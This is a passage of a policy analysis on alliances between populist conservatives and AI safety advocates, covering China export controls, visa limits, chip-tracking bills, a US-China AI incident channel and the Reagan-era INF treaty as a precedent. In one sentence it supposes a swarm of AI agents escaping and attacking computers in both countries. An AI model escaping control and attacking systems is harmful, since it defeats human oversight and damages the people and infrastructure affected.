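Finally, the issue is becoming a Democratic one. *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard*, a column in The Blaze, warned of this in November 2025. On 17 November 2026, leading House Democrats and some of their incoming colleagues called for a national moratorium on new data centers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). If voters come to see the cause as Democratic, conservatives who oppose a data center for local reasons may be slower to join a broader campaign. Hawley's support counters that perception, and Democrats will still need a few Republican votes like his in the Senate. They will have to decide whether to offer him only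 his guarantee on electricity rates or also insist on safety reviews.

Safety advocates could find out fairly cheaply how much of their agenda local opponents of data centers would support. A pollster could ask these opponents whether they would still want limits on the AI inside a data center if the company paid for its own power, used little water and built in another county.

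## China policy and the conflict over international agreements

An uncontrollable superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether a Chinese or an American company built it. Safety advocates who want a halt therefore generally want it to bind China too, which would require negotiations and a way for each government to check that the other is complying. Many of their allies on the populist right regard Beijing as an enemy that would cheat on any agreement. The joint declarations avoided this disagreement by not mentioning China.

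Cutting off China's supply of advanced chips is an alternative to an international agreement, and populists can support it without trusting the Chinese government. But it would slow only China. If American companies carried on as before, they would gain a longer lead in a race that MIRI wants to end. The United States could use that lead to slow its own development, but the lead of about a year that Donald Trump claims is probably too short for a halt that lasts until scientists know how to control superintelligence.

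### What each side proposes

Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform in October 2026 that calls for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). In Mint's *AI national security threat*, the group's chair, Amy Kremer, argues that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, because a spy can learn a company's research plans and partners without stealing a whole model. Mint mentions a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China and an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a conference room. The OpenAI engineer is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence, so stricter visas for new arrivals would not have affected him.

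Steve Bannon has demanded that China be cut off from American technology and that Chinese AI staff be expelled. An opinion article in The Fulcrum says he also "railed against" the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to Chinese customers.

Josh Hawley has sought to restrict both AI ties with China and AI companies at home. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint AI research. That September he and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control, before companies deploy them. Neither bill provides for an agreement with Beijing, and the research ban, read literally, would cover joint work on safety.

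In November 2025, MIRI's researchers drafted an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act's duties begin, and monitor large groups of AI chips in both countries. Much of the draft concerns verification because the researchers assume the parties distrust each other. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

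| Measure | Populist right | Safety advocates | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Humans First and Bannon want them; Hawley proposed a ban on AI exports to China | Many support them; MIRI would monitor American chips too | Good for now |
| Visa limits | Humans First wants restrictions; Bannon wants Chinese staff expelled | Not in MIRI's draft | Poor |
| Inspection | Government tests of American models, but no mutual inspection | MIRI wants both countries to accept it | Poor |
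| Shared incident reporting | No proposal | Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Cold War direct line as a model | Possible |
| Mutual halt | Bannon signed the call for a prohibition but wants American development to continue | MIRI's main demand; other groups ask for less | Poor |

The alliance is most comfortable with statements about domestic policy. The Decoder reports that staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the May 2026 letter on testing alongside Bannon and Kremer. Signing it did not require agreement on China policy. The letter called for "American strength, American security, and the protection of our people first", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

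### How chip controls could help a halt

Verifying a halt would depend on tracking chips, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can design or manufacture. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and require owners to keep large numbers of them in registered data centers. Inspectors could then check that no one was using them for a forbidden training run. Keeping a large group of unregistered chips would itself be a violation.

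Nvidia cannot currently account for all of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026, after nearly twelve hours of closed-door questioning, that some had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A law requiring chipmakers to track their products would help hawks catch smugglers and give future inspectors the beginnings of an inventory.

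A complete ban on sales would help inspectors less. They can't use trackers in Nvidia's chips to monitor a data center full of chips from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. He has a financial interest in selling chips, but if he is right, a ban would gradually move Chinese AI onto hardware that only Beijing can count. Limits on chipmaking machines would partly address this problem by making it harder for Huawei to produce good chips in large numbers.

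The partners also disagree about what export controls are for. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he says that stronger controls would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. This works only if a president can offer to relax them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls are important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. Someone who wants the controls for that reason would lose the whole benefit by trading them away.

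### Foreign researchers

The Commerce Department's June 2026 controls on Anthropic were an early example of strict nationality rules. On 12 June the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one in the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and locked out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

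*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes screening people in sensitive roles instead of excluding all foreign nationals. It points out that staff who test a model for dangerous knowledge about weapons may see information that export law already controls. Safety advocates want companies to do more of that testing, and a ban based on nationality would remove some of the people who can do it. Some Chinese researchers who had to leave would probably continue their work in China.

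The order took two leading models off the market for over two weeks, which safety advocates who want slower development might still welcome. But it restricted who could use the models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones.

Populists and safety advocates could cooperate more easily on preventing the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing them, and suggests that Congress could make companies fix this before they train anything more powerful. Populists could support such a rule to stop Chinese spies, and safety advocates could support it because it might delay the next model.

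### The dialogue with China

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Three days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that America "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted by Mint. He may see no contradiction, since talks between two governments leave both free to withdraw.

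Neither MIRI nor Humans First appears to have made a prominent statement about the dialogue, so one has to infer their views from what each camp said around the same time. At the Pro-Human Assembly, ten days before the dialogue was announced, Bernie Sanders called for a treaty and Bannon called for a quarantine. Humans First published its platform three weeks after the announcement. Safety advocates who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's Cold War comparison have an obvious reason to welcome the incident channel, since it would let one government warn the other if, for example, a swarm of AI agents escaped and began attacking computers in both countries.

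Bannon could accept a warning channel without giving up his quarantine, just as Washington kept a direct line to Moscow while restricting what it sold there. Such a channel requires little trust and doesn't limit what either country builds. He would find it harder to accept if warnings led to requests for technical details or visits to data centers. Nothing suggests that the dialogue had reached that stage by early December.

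Democrats were also pressing Trump on chips. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressuring him over his dealings with Xi, and Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the meeting. Safety advocates who hope the new Democratic majority will prefer negotiation to export controls may be disappointed.

The administration has combined talks with restrictions. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year, the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips remotely. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. This information would also help with verifying a treaty, because inspectors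 need to know who is using the chips as well as where they are.

The same rule formally cancelled a Biden-era rule that the government had said it would not enforce. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the cancellation removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. Blocking chip shipments does little good if someone can send a finished model abroad over the internet.

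### Chip limits in the defence bill

Congress came close to limiting chip sales in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones, but it was dropped from the annual defence bill after Huang met Trump. Weeks later the administration approved the Nvidia sales that Bannon attacked, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Business Times notes that most Republicans stayed quiet.

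Lawmakers tried again with the defence bill for 2027. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports a move in July to include three measures on exports to China. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

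The push became much stronger in November. News reports linked Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang said he never believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Lau and colleagues also describe licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped yet. House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding restrictions to the final bill.

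The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four of the proposals:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. Its latest version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, Lau and colleagues report.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them.
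- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries.

The Chip Security Act would help a future treaty most because it creates a way to locate chips. A permanent ban could hinder a treaty. It would stop a president from selling access to chips for a share of the revenue, but also from offering access in exchange for inspections, unless Congress changed the law.

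The final text was still unsettled on 3 December 2026. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. Some conservatives still objected. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave the AI chip industry alone.

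If the four bills pass, safety advocates and populists will both get something they wanted, but neither group will have been decisive. Republican leaders who had let the GAIN AI Act die changed their position after a spy scandal. They also had a reason to settle the terms themselves because Democrats were about to take over Congress. A senator can vote for all four bills because of China's military without considering the risk of losing control of AI. None of the bills would make American developers slow down.

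### When a hawk signed a treaty

Hawks have sometimes backed arms control with a government they despised. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons "a very dangerous fraud" in a speech to the National Association of Evangelicals, which now lobbies on AI. Less than five years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

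Reagan had something to trade because the United States had begun deploying its own missiles of this kind in Europe in late 1983. Gorbachev then agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and to let inspectors into Soviet bases. The treaty also banned the whole class of weapon, so even one missile found after the deadline would be a violation. Some conservative activists compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, who had appeased Hitler, but Reagan's record made the charge hard to believe. Only four Republican senators voted against the treaty.

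An AI agreement could use chips as a bargaining tool, but it would be harder to verify than a missile treaty. Missiles have no civilian use, while the chips that train a dangerous model also run ordinary businesses. Inspections would also have to be mutual. Soviet inspectors were stationed for years outside a rocket plant in Utah, and Bannon's audience would have to accept Chinese inspectors at American data centers.

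Populists can cite the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a reason to refuse a new agreement. Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and he complained that it had never bound China. But the treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, and American officials date the first tests of the banned missile to about 2008. The alleged cheating is therefore a better argument for permanent inspections than for refusing an agreement.

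Reagan could persuade conservatives to accept the treaty because they did not suspect him of being soft on Moscow. Trump may have enough standing on the right to persuade them to accept an agreement with Beijing, but he would have to ask for limits on a danger he has called a hoax.
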